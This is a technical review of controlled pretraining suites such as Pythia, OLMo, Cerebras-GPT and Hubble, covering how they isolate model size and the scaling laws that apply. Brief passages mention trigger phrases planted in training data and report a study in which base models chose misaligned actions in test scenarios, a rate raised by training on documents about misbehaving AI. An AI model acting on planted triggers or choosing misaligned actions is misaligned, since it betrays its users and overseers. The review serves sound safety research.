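# Controlled pretraining model suites for isolating the effect of scale

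## What it means to isolate the effect of scale

A controlled pretraining suite is a set of language models of different sizes that share their training data and, as far as possible, every other training choice. This lets researchers attribute differences between a small model and a large one to size, which ordinary model releases rarely allow. The builders also publish copies of each model from various points in its training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known suite, built at the open research group EleutherAI, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

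Safety researchers have a practical reason to isolate the effect of scale: most experiments run on small models, which are cheaper, while the models people worry about are large. A clean result at one billion parameters gives little reassurance about larger models if an unwanted behavior, such as reproducing private text or responding to a trigger phrase planted in the training data, gets worse with size. The result is much more useful if the behavior doesn't change with size.

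### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. Pretraining runs the model on D tokens of text in batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. The data order is the sequence of the batches, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

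A model's parameter count, N, depends on whether it includes the embeddings, a lookup table that turns each entry of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left them out because models of different depths then fell on one curve. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 counted all parameters, so the two most cited studies of scale measure size differently. The difference matters mainly for small models. Pythia's "70M" model has only 18.9 million parameters outside the embeddings, while the "12B" model has 11.3 billion, so the suite spans a factor of about 600 by the non-embedding count but about 170 by the total. Biderman and colleagues name the Pythia models by the total but recommend the non-embedding count for most analyses.

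Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

and the 6 has a simple origin, which Kaplan and colleagues spell out. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, another 4N. For the largest Pythia model, with 11.33 billion non-embedding parameters and 299.9 billion tokens, this gives 6 × 11.33 billion × 299.9 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations. The estimate ignores the part of the attention mechanism whose cost grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan's fuller formula that omission comes to about 3% of the parameter term for the 12B model but about a third for the 70M one, another reason to be a little wary at the bottom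 end of a suite.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has had no instruction or safety training. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and often reinforcement learning. Some developers add a "midtraining" stage between the two, on a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Almost all the controlled suites consist of base models, while the products people talk to have also gone through these later stages.

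### Why ordinary releases say little about size

Developers build each model in a family to be as good as possible for its purpose, so the small and large models differ in many ways besides size. If they score differently on a safety test, the difference cannot be attributed to scale alone.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), for example, gives the training budgets of Google's Gemma 3 models as 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. From the smallest model to the largest, N grows 27-fold and D sevenfold, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from 2,000 to about 520. The 1B model also lacks the image encoder that the others have and accepts a quarter of their context length.

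Post-training can differ by size too. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the six lightweight Qwen3 models learn from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, a technique called distillation. If the 8B and 32B models refuse the same requests, a researcher can't tell from this whether size has no effect on refusal or the smaller model learned its refusals from the larger one.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI derived the family's base models from one another. The developers cut a 24B model down to 14B by removing the less important layers and dimensions, and trained the result to match the original's output probabilities. They then cut the 14B model down to 8B, and the 8B model to 3B. Later, ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples left the 3B model verbose and prone to repeat itself endlessly, so they trained it to imitate a stronger reasoning model instead.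 These are sensible engineering choices, but they mean that comparing the 3B and 14B models compares their training histories as well as their sizes.

Comparing models from different families makes it even harder to isolate the effect of scale. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, the gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. They could also produce the gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models. The most likely explanation is that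 newer pretraining data contains more material resembling the tests. Someone who plotted the original scores against size or compute without knowing this would get the wrong curve, and might report a sudden jump in ability that was due in large part to the data.

### The causal question

An invented example shows the problem in its purest form. A company trains a 1-billion-parameter model on corpus A and a 10-billion-parameter model on corpus B. Corpus B is a later web crawl and happens to contain many articles about AI systems turning down dangerous requests. On a safety test the small model picks the safe answer 60% of the time, the large one 85%. The company announces that safety improves with scale. But suppose somebody trains the two missing combinations as well:

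| Invented scores: share of safe answers | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 60% | 85% |
| 10 billion parameters | 60% | 85% |

Size did nothing. The company had looked at two cells on the diagonal, where size and corpus change together.

What one wants to know is the answer to a counterfactual question: what would this behavior have been had only N changed? Write Y(N, Z) for the score of a model of size N, where Z stands for everything else (data, token count, data order, training settings, post-training). The difference between a large release L and a small release S then splits in two:

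Y(N_L, Z_L) − Y(N_S, Z_S) = [Y(N_L, Z_S) − Y(N_S, Z_S)] + [Y(N_L, Z_L) − Y(N_L, Z_S)].

The first bracket is the effect of size under the small model's recipe (0 points in the invented example), and the second is the effect of the changed recipe (25 points). Ordinary releases give only the left-hand side, because nobody has trained the large model on the small model's recipe. A controlled suite is designed to make Z_L equal to Z_S, so that the second bracket vanishes. Even then, the answer is specific to that Z, since size might matter on one corpus and not on another.

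Changing the training data can shift a safety score substantially even when model size is fixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) held size at 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. On the questions drawn from articles, the base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with most AI-related text filtered out, 51% with about 1% extra synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, and 9% with a similar amount of documents about well-behaved AI.

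The 9% calls for some caution, because the researchers generated those documents around the same scenarios as the questions. A second set of questions, with no matching documents, is a better check. On that set, the good documents still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. The error bars reflect variation between eight phrasings of the prompt, and each condition has only one model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Still, a 34-point drop on unrelated questions, with no change in N, is larger than many of the effects attributed to scale.

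### Three meanings of "scale"

A study can hold everything else fixed only after specifying what varies, and "scale" can mean parameter count (N), dataset size (D) or training compute (C). Kaplan and colleagues used the word for all three and fitted a separate curve to each. In their fits, doubling N with ample data cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling D with a large enough model cut it by about 6%. Later researchers revised how N and D should grow together but kept the distinction among the three quantities.

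If scale means N alone, the experiment is to train models of several sizes on the same tokens, as in Pythia. If it means D alone, the experiment is to train one architecture on more and more text. Using checkpoints from a single long run takes less compute than separate runs, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not quite the same as the model a shorter, finished run would have produced, because developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) runs the two experiments separately. It compares base models of different sizes within several families, then compares ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI.

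Developers of commercial models mostly use "scale" to mean compute, with N and D rising together. To study this, researchers fix a budget C, train models of many sizes under it, pick the best, and repeat at a higher budget. Within a single budget, larger models get fewer training tokens. At 10²⁰ operations, a 1-billion-parameter model gets about 17 billion tokens, and a 2-billion-parameter model gets about 8 billion. Comparing these two models doesn't isolate N, because D differs too.

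Whether scale widens the gaps between dialects can depend on which of these experiments one runs. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) trained 255 models at fixed budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations and measured how well they predict written English from various countries, compared with English from the United States. As compute grew, some countries caught up and others fell further behind. Growing N alone on a fixed number of tokens produced similar shifts. Growing D alone improved predictions for every country but left the gaps almost unchanged. The D-only result comes from a model with 40 million parameters, so I would not rely on it for larger ones.

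Varying N alone is an idealization, because a network with more parameters has to be wider or deeper and usually needs different settings to train well. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with N fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected loss. It is unclear whether the same is true of bias or deception. Held and colleagues warn that tuning settings inconsistently across sizes can distort a scaling trend.

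### What a scientific suite requires

Biderman and colleagues set three requirements to address these worries. *Public access* means that the models and their training data are publicly available. *Training provenance* means that intermediate checkpoints are available, every model trains on the data in the same order, each checkpoint can be matched to the exact text the model had processed by then, and the procedure and settings are well documented. *Consistency across scale* means that models of all sizes share one set of design decisions, that these decisions are reasonably close to common practice, and that the sizes span several orders of magnitude of N.

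They checked six popular families, including GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM, and found none that met all three requirements. Because nothing better was available, an influential 2022 study of memorization by Carlini and colleagues had used the GPT-Neo family, whose models were trained on slightly different datasets, in different orders, and with irregular checkpoints.

Using the same design at every size can put some models at a disadvantage, since the best choice for a large model may be a poor one for a small model. The Pythia team used the same network layout for all eight model sizes because it speeds up training, although the accepted advice was to avoid it below 6 billion parameters. They expected it to hurt the small models, but these did as well as OPT models of the same size.

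Training every model in a suite on the same data in the same known order makes comparisons at any checkpoint fair, because after 10,000 steps the small and the large model have processed identical text. It also lets researchers count accurately how often a name appeared in a model's training. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, holds 334 billion tokens, but each model trained on only 300 billion, so a document can be in the Pile and never have reached the standard models. Researchers therefore have to count names in the training batches. A known order also lets them return to a checkpoint and repeat the rest of the run with a single change. Biderman and colleagues did this by replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training. If the rerun had also shuffled the data, they could not have been confident that the pronouns caused the change in bias.

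### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can get safety evidence from controlled models in several ways, which require very different amounts of compute. Measuring models that have already been released takes the least, but it gives a trend over only a handful of sizes, and anything the suite failed to control may affect that trend. In randomized insertion, the researcher randomly chooses which texts go into the training data and how often, so that a text's natural popularity on the web can't explain the result. A partial rerun resumes from a checkpoint with one thing changed. It takes a fraction of the compute of a full run but can't show what the same change would have done earlier in training. Training from scratch can show this, but it took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each of the 6.9B models that Tice and colleagues describe. Repeating a run with a different random seed, which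 changes only the initial parameters and the data order, shows how much results vary by chance. Finally, researchers can put several base models through the same post-training and see which differences survive. Tice and colleagues did this too. Under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the post-trained model that had seen documents about good AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had seen documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary model, although it had been worse before post-training.

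## The open model suites and what each keeps the same

Under a strict definition, a controlled suite has models of many sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, with checkpoints that anyone can download. Pythia meets all four conditions. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite for research on memorization that comes close but has only two sizes. The other well-known releases each miss at least one condition, mostly because their builders were studying a different question.

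### Pythia

The 2023 release from Biderman and colleagues has models in eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. The suite later gained two smaller sizes, 14M and 31M. The team trained each of the original eight sizes twice, once on the Pile, a curated English collection from 2020, and once on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

Every run lasts 143,000 steps, with one batch per step. A batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the totals are

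1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per batch,

2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens per run.

Pythia uses one batch size for every model, which keeps step numbers comparable across the suite, but the standard advice is to train small models on small batches. For models below 1 billion parameters, Pythia's batches are four to eight times the usual size. The team saw no convergence problems, and the large batches let them spread the 70M run over 32 GPUs instead of 4.

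Each run leaves 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained model at step 0, ten more come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come at every thousandth step. The doubling gives fine detail at the start, when a model changes fastest. The later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so researchers can use the released checkpoints to locate the onset of a behavior there only to within a thousand steps.

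A copy of the Pile isn't enough to reconstruct those batches, because the training software shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences. One sequence can contain the end of a legal opinion and the start of a forum post. Biderman and colleagues publish the tokenized files and a script that rebuilds the data loader, the program that feeds batches to the model, so anyone can print any of the 143,000 batches. The fixed order is also useful for training new models that are comparable with the old ones. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains new 31M models on the preshuffled copy of the Pile that EleutherAI distributes.

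The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it make about one and a half passes over the data. By simple division, the second pass begins near step 98,700. Researchers can study the effect of repeated data by comparing checkpoints from before and after that point. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. They also found no clear benefit from deduplication, contrary to several earlier papers, possibly because the Pile's builders had deliberately repeated some of its better sources.

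*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the checkpoints of Pythia's 1B model have a defect and that no public training-loss logs exist for the 14M and 31M models. If a trend depends on the 1B point, it is probably worth checking whether the trend holds without that point.

### Older families: GPT-Neo and OPT

GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's earlier family, has six models ranging from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. It fails the strict test on both data and order. Biderman and colleagues count at least 30 checkpoints for every model.

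OPT, from Meta, covers a much wider range of sizes than Pythia. Its nine models have from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens from a broader mix of text that includes parts of the Pile. The suite is very useful for comparing finished models of different sizes, but it falls short on checkpoints, because at least one size has only two. Meta also published the engineers' logbook from training the 175B model, which records hardware failures, restarts and mid-run changes to the settings. The logbook is valuable partly as a warning. If engineers adjust the largest model's learning rate by hand to rescue a training run, that model no longer has the same recipe as the small ones, and most developers don't publish these adjustments.

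### Suites that change the token count with size

*Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, that the chip maker Cerebras trained on the Pile. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a compute budget according to DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The number of tokens therefore grew with model size, from 2.2 billion for the smallest model to 257.1 billion for the largest, so the models did not all train on identical data.

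Batch size also varies across the models, from 246,000 tokens for the smallest to about 2 million for the largest ones, and the 13B model's batch grew partway through its run. Some models reduce their learning rate (the size of each parameter update) along a straight line and others along a cosine curve. Cerebras also trained a second set of five models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, with maximal update parameterization. This method adjusts the initial weights and the learning rates of individual layers to the network's width, so that a base learning rate tuned on a tiny model also works on larger ones. All five models use the same base learning rate, but their batch sizes differ.

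Dey and colleagues released the finished models and the code. Their suite and Pythia both use the Pile, but they have different vocabularies and so divide text into tokens slightly differently. Comparing the two suites' losses therefore requires a correction, which Dey and colleagues made in their own comparisons.

The 255 models of Held and colleagues trade model size against training tokens at fixed compute, as the previous section described. There are 85 models for each of three corpora: CommonPile, which contains openly licensed text; DCLM Baseline, a filtered web crawl; and Nemotron-CC, which mixes web pages with synthetic rephrasings of them. Formulas set the training settings from the network's width and the compute budget, so the suite fails the strict test by design. Its strength is that a researcher who finds a trend on one corpus can check whether it holds on the other two. Pythia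 allows only a comparison between its standard and deduplicated versions. The suite's largest compute budget is 10²⁰ operations, about a two-hundredth of what the 12B Pythia model took.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) varies the data much more. It combines 25 data recipes with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Some recipes are whole corpora, such as C4 or Dolma. Others change one thing, for example by removing the code from Dolma, keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality score, or blending two corpora in different proportions. Every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, which is about 100 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model.

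The purpose was to test how well experiments on small models predict which data will be best for a larger one. Ranking the recipes with 150M-parameter models identified the better recipe at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. The wrong predictions in the other 20% are a reason for caution about data experiments at one small size, though some of them must be due to noise between recipes of nearly equal quality.

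DataDecide was planned to have three complete runs only for the 1B models. Magnusson and colleagues meant to stop the second and third seeds of the smaller models after 25% of the planned compute. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that three of the four extra-seed runs at 150M and 300M on one recipe went past their budget, one of them to step 351,260. At a given step, such a run may have had a different learning rate from other runs of the same size and recipe. The same paper reports that data order matched between a 150M run and a 1B run, based on a comparison of digital fingerprints of the two sequences.

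### Suites that repeat the same run

MultiBERTs (2022) contains 25 BERT-base models that differ only in their random seeds. BERT is an older type of model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias* that only five of the runs come with intermediate checkpoints, 28 each. Researchers can use MultiBERTs to measure chance variation between runs, but not the effect of scale, because all the models are the same size.

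For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs of each Pythia model at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters. With the original, each size has ten runs, each with the full 154 checkpoints. The software shuffles the documents before it cuts the text into sequences, so changing the seed changes both the sequences and their order. The team released a preshuffled dataset for each seed, and models of different sizes with the same seed can be compared on the same text.

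Every Pythia model above 410 million parameters still comes from a single run. DataDecide has three seeds for its 1-billion-parameter models. There are ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues point out that their checkpoints are not public.

### OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI builds its OLMo models to compete with other open models, and publishes nearly everything about how it made them. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first generation, which was trained on Dolma, a corpus of trillions of tokens. Dolma's builders also published their tools for filtering documents by language, quality and content, removing duplicates and mixing sources. Researchers can therefore change a filter and rebuild the corpus, which is harder when only the finished corpus is available.

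Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) present models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and the institute also released a 1B version. The models come with full training data, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2 is at least as open as Pythia, but it is a worse test of size because the training recipe changes between models. The 7B model's main training stage was one pass over about 4 trillion tokens (*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, 2026). The 13B model trained on about 5 trillion and the 32B on about 6 trillion.

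The late stages also differ. After the main stage, OLMo 2 models go through midtraining on a specialized data mix called Dolmino. The institute made the final 7B, 13B and 32B models by averaging the weights of several midtraining runs, which were longer for the two larger sizes. An averaged model isn't a point on any single training run, so it can differ from the last released checkpoint for reasons other than additional training. Main-stage checkpoints at equal token counts are safer for comparing sizes, though still imperfect.

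OLMo 3 comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, with a mix that includes about 10% code from one source, synthetic mathematics and a small share of synthetic reasoning examples. OLMo 3 base models have therefore already been trained on the kind of worked reasoning that developers used to add later. The Pythia models had no such stage. If OLMo 3 7B and Pythia 6.9B behave differently on a safety test, size is not a likely explanation because they are about equally large, but many other differences between them could be.

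The institute behind OLMo also releases the models after each stage of post-training, a major advantage over Pythia, which has no comparable releases. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) used these models to follow OLMo 2 at four sizes from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and to identify the stage at which the models stopped adapting to a user's dialect. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also uses six checkpoints from partway through the training of the 7B Instruct model.

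### Hubble and a newer suite

Hubble's main set has eight models, covering every combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the corpus. One version is ordinary web text from DCLM, and the other adds passages that Wei and colleagues inserted to study memorization. The shorter runs use the first 100 billion tokens of the longer ones. All the models use batches of 2,097,152 tokens, as Pythia does, and a peak learning rate of 0.0004. Pythia's peak rate decreases as the models get larger, from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B.

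Using the same learning rate for both sizes makes Hubble more tightly controlled than Pythia in one respect, although that rate may suit one size better than the other. Wei and colleagues released the checkpoints, data and code, along with 13 further models that vary factors such as the timing of the insertions and the number of layers. Two sizes can show whether an effect grows with scale, but not whether the growth levels off or speeds up. Training more sizes would have taken a great deal of compute. At 100 billion tokens, the 1B model took about 1,130 GPU-hours and the 8B about 7,620, and the whole project took roughly 200,000.

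*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a suite that copies Pythia's layout in Mandarin. Its five models range from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same 30 billion tokens of web text. The researchers trained them on two A100 GPUs and analyzed 40 checkpoints of each. The models are small and process only 256 tokens at a time, so they are a poor substitute for a modern chatbot. But they could help show whether a pattern in Pythia depends on English, and an ordinary university group could afford to train a fixed-token suite of this size.

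### The suites side by side

Token counts in the table are for the main pretraining stage. The last column covers only versions that the builders released as part of the suite.

| Suite and year | Sizes | Corpus | Tokens per model | Same tokens in the same order at every size? | Checkpoints | Seeds per size | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, 2022 | 1 | Wikipedia and books | Equal | One size only | 28 for five runs, final only for the rest | 25 | No |
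| GPT-Neo family, 2021–22 | 6 (125M–20B) | Versions of the Pile | Varies | No | At least 30 per model | 1 | No |
| OPT, 2022 | 9 (125M–175B) | Broad mix with parts of the Pile | 300B | Unclear | As few as 2 per model | 1 | No |
| Pythia, 2023 | 10 (14M–12B) | The Pile; eight sizes also on a deduplicated copy | 299.9B | Yes | 154 per model | 1 | No |
| Cerebras-GPT, 2023 | 7 (111M–13B) | The Pile | 2.2B–257B | No | Final models | 1 | No |
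| OLMo 1, 2024 | 2 (1B, 7B) | Dolma | Over 2T | No | Hundreds | 1 | 7B |
| OLMo 2, 2024–25 | 4 (1B–32B) | OLMo-Mix, then Dolmino | 4T–6T | No | Thousands in all | 1 | All sizes |
| OLMo 3, 2025 | 2 (7B, 32B) | Dolma 3, then a new Dolmino | Nearly 6T | No | Many, from three stages | 1 | Both sizes |
| DataDecide, 2025 | 14 (4M–1B) | 25 recipes | 100 per parameter | No | Over 30,000 in all | 3, mostly partial below 1B | No |
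| PolyPythias, 2025 | 5 (14M–410M) | The Pile | 299.9B | Yes, within a seed | 154 per run | 10 | No |
| Held and colleagues, 2025 | Many, at each compute budget | 3 corpora | Set by compute budget | No | Released | 1 | No |
| Hubble, 2025 | 2 (1B, 8B) | DCLM, with and without insertions | 100B or 500B | Yes | Released | 1 | No |
| Mandarin Pythia, 2026 | 5 (14M–1.4B) | Chinese web text | 30B | Same data, order unstated | 40 analyzed per model | 1 | No |

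### Why researchers still use Pythia

Pythia's models are weak and their data is old by current standards. They were trained on the Pile, which predates ChatGPT by two years and so contains almost nothing written by or about modern chat assistants. This makes Pythia a poor choice for studying how a model learns ideas about AI from its training text. Pythia's models were also trained on 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

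For many other questions, the control matters more than the quality of the models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses Pythia because its vocabulary and corpus are both public, which makes it possible to count how often each token occurred in the training data. Pythia is also useful for studying the very beginning of training. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes after about a billion tokens, and Pythia has ten checkpoints by then. Pythia also has many small models that run on modest hardware, and PolyPythias repeats the training of five of them with different random seeds.

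The age of the corpus may matter less than it seems for some basic abilities. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked when Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and two models from the LLM360 project learned to do 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or forming a plural. The order was similar across the families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The orders agreed when the researchers defined "learned" as reaching a fixed accuracy, but not when they measured each model against its own best score. They also left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters, which performed too poorly. These results are not evidence that older models are good guides to refusal or deception, which depend far more on later training.

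OLMo 3 is a better choice for someone who needs a modern recipe with every training stage open, though it has only two sizes, which differ in some ways besides size. DataDecide is suited to testing whether a finding holds across corpora, as long as models of up to a billion parameters are large enough to show the behavior. Pythia and Hubble are still more or less the only options for studying size alone above a billion parameters with a known data order.

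## How many tokens each size sees

All the standard Pythia models were trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens, which is about 25 tokens per parameter for the 12B model and more than 4,000 for the 70M model. So even in a well-controlled suite, the smallest model is trained far past the compute-optimal point, while the largest stops close to it.

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so when N changes, suite builders can hold only one of D, D/N and C constant. A fixed-token suite, such as Pythia, gives every size the same D. A compute-optimal suite, such as Cerebras-GPT, raises D in proportion to N, keeping D/N at about 20. An equal-compute, or IsoFLOP, suite trains many sizes at each of several compute budgets, so within one budget D falls as N rises.

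### A formula for the loss

The clearest way to see what each design varies is a formula from the Chinchilla study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a finite number of updates on a finite sample of text. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit, so they are specific to the corpus, vocabulary and type of network used.

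In a fixed-token suite, only the size term shrinks as the models grow, so the loss levels off at E + B/D^β, a floor that depends on the dataset. In a compute-optimal suite, both terms shrink and the loss approaches E. In an equal-compute suite, a larger N reduces the size term but increases the data term, so the plot of loss against N for a single budget is U-shaped. Models on the left of the U are too small for their budget, and those on the right were trained on too little text.

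To find the bottom of the U, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

which means that at the optimum, 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit puts these exponents at 0.46 and 0.54. Two other methods in the study gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.49 and 0.51. If both exponents are near one half, N and D should grow at about the same rate, so their ratio should stay roughly constant. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the source of the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

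*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users will often overtrain a small model on purpose, because it is cheaper to run. The Gemma 3 models, at roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, are closer to Pythia 160M (about 1,900) than to any Cerebras-GPT model. The smallest Pythia models use training compute inefficiently, but their ratios resemble those of the small models people now use.

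The formula is also only one possible description of the data. It implies that adding parameters never hurts when D is fixed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an alternative in which, for any finite amount of text, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a critical model size, even with unlimited compute. The two formulas agree near the bottom of the U, so the choice between them probably matters most for very large models trained on little data.

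### Pythia and Cerebras-GPT on the same test

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT make a good example because both were trained on the Pile. Dey and colleagues measured both on the Pile's test set and also reported average accuracy over seven tests of common sense and simple science.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) | Test loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
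| Pythia 410M | 299.9B | about 730 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.971 | 41.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 299.9B | about 107 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.720 | 51.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 299.9B | about 25 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.582 | 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 53.0B | about 20 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 | 46.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 257.1B | about 20 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.572 | 57.0% |

Loss falls by 0.138 from 2.8B to 12B parameters in Pythia, and by nearly twice as much, 0.262, from 2.7B to 13B in Cerebras-GPT. The increase in size is slightly larger in Cerebras-GPT, but that explains little of the difference, since loss falls by 0.066 per doubling of size in Pythia and 0.116 in Cerebras-GPT.

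The extra drop comes almost entirely from the small end. The two largest models were trained on similar amounts of text and finished within 0.010 of each other. The 2.7B and 2.8B models are nearly the same size, but the Pythia model was trained on 5.7 times as much text, and its loss is 0.114 lower. Adding those two gaps to Pythia's 0.138 gives exactly 0.262. The Cerebras-GPT trend is steeper because its small models were trained on less text. The suites also differ in network layout and some training settings, so the amount of text may not account for all of the difference. Dey and colleagues put the ordinary variation between repeated runs at about 0.35% of the loss, or 0.006 here, far too small to explain a gap of 0.114.

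In the table, Pythia 410M and Cerebras-GPT 2.7B both took about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations to train, and the larger model did much better with less than a fifth of the text. Cerebras-GPT 2.7B therefore looks worse than Pythia at equal size but better at equal compute.

Dey and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their own models, which gives the loss for a training budget of f operations at about 20 tokens per parameter:

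L(f) = (f / 5.984 × 10²²)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066.

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the first part by about 16%. The curve approaches 0.5066 with unlimited compute, but the largest model only reached 1.572, so that constant is a poor estimate of how predictable text is.

The law provides a standard for judging how much compute a fixed-token suite wastes. Pythia 12B has a loss 0.3% above the law's value for its budget. Using the rounded compute figures that Dey and colleagues list, the excess is about 2% for the 2.8B model, 7% for the 410M and 22% for the 70M. The penalty rises smoothly with the number of tokens per parameter, τ, and Dey and colleagues give an approximate formula for it:

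penalty ≈ 0.023 × [½ ln(τ/20)]².

They derived this from points they read off a plot in the Chinchilla study, which used a different corpus, but it still comes close for most of Pythia. It gives 1.6% for the 2.8B model and 7.4% for the 410M, though only 17% for the 70M. The loss formula may explain this regularity. If α and β are equal, and the fits suggest they are close, then at fixed compute the part of the loss above E is proportional to Aτ^(α/2) + Bτ^(−α/2), so its relative increase depends only on τ.

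The bottom of the U is very flat, so hitting exactly 20 tokens per parameter does not matter much. At 40, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.3%, less than the variation between repeated runs. In small experiments at 111M, 256M and 590M parameters, Dey and colleagues found the lowest losses between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter.

Accuracy shows the same effect. When Dey and colleagues plotted average accuracy against size on logarithmic scales, the Cerebras-GPT points stayed on a straight line, while the Pythia and OPT curves bent away from theirs. From 6.7B to 13B parameters, OPT gains less than one point (54.8% to 55.6%), while Cerebras-GPT gains almost six (51.2% to 57.0%). OPT probably gains so little because all its models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones were getting close to the limit set by the dataset. Someone with only the OPT models might instead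 conclude that size stops helping at around 10 billion parameters.

### Many sizes at each budget

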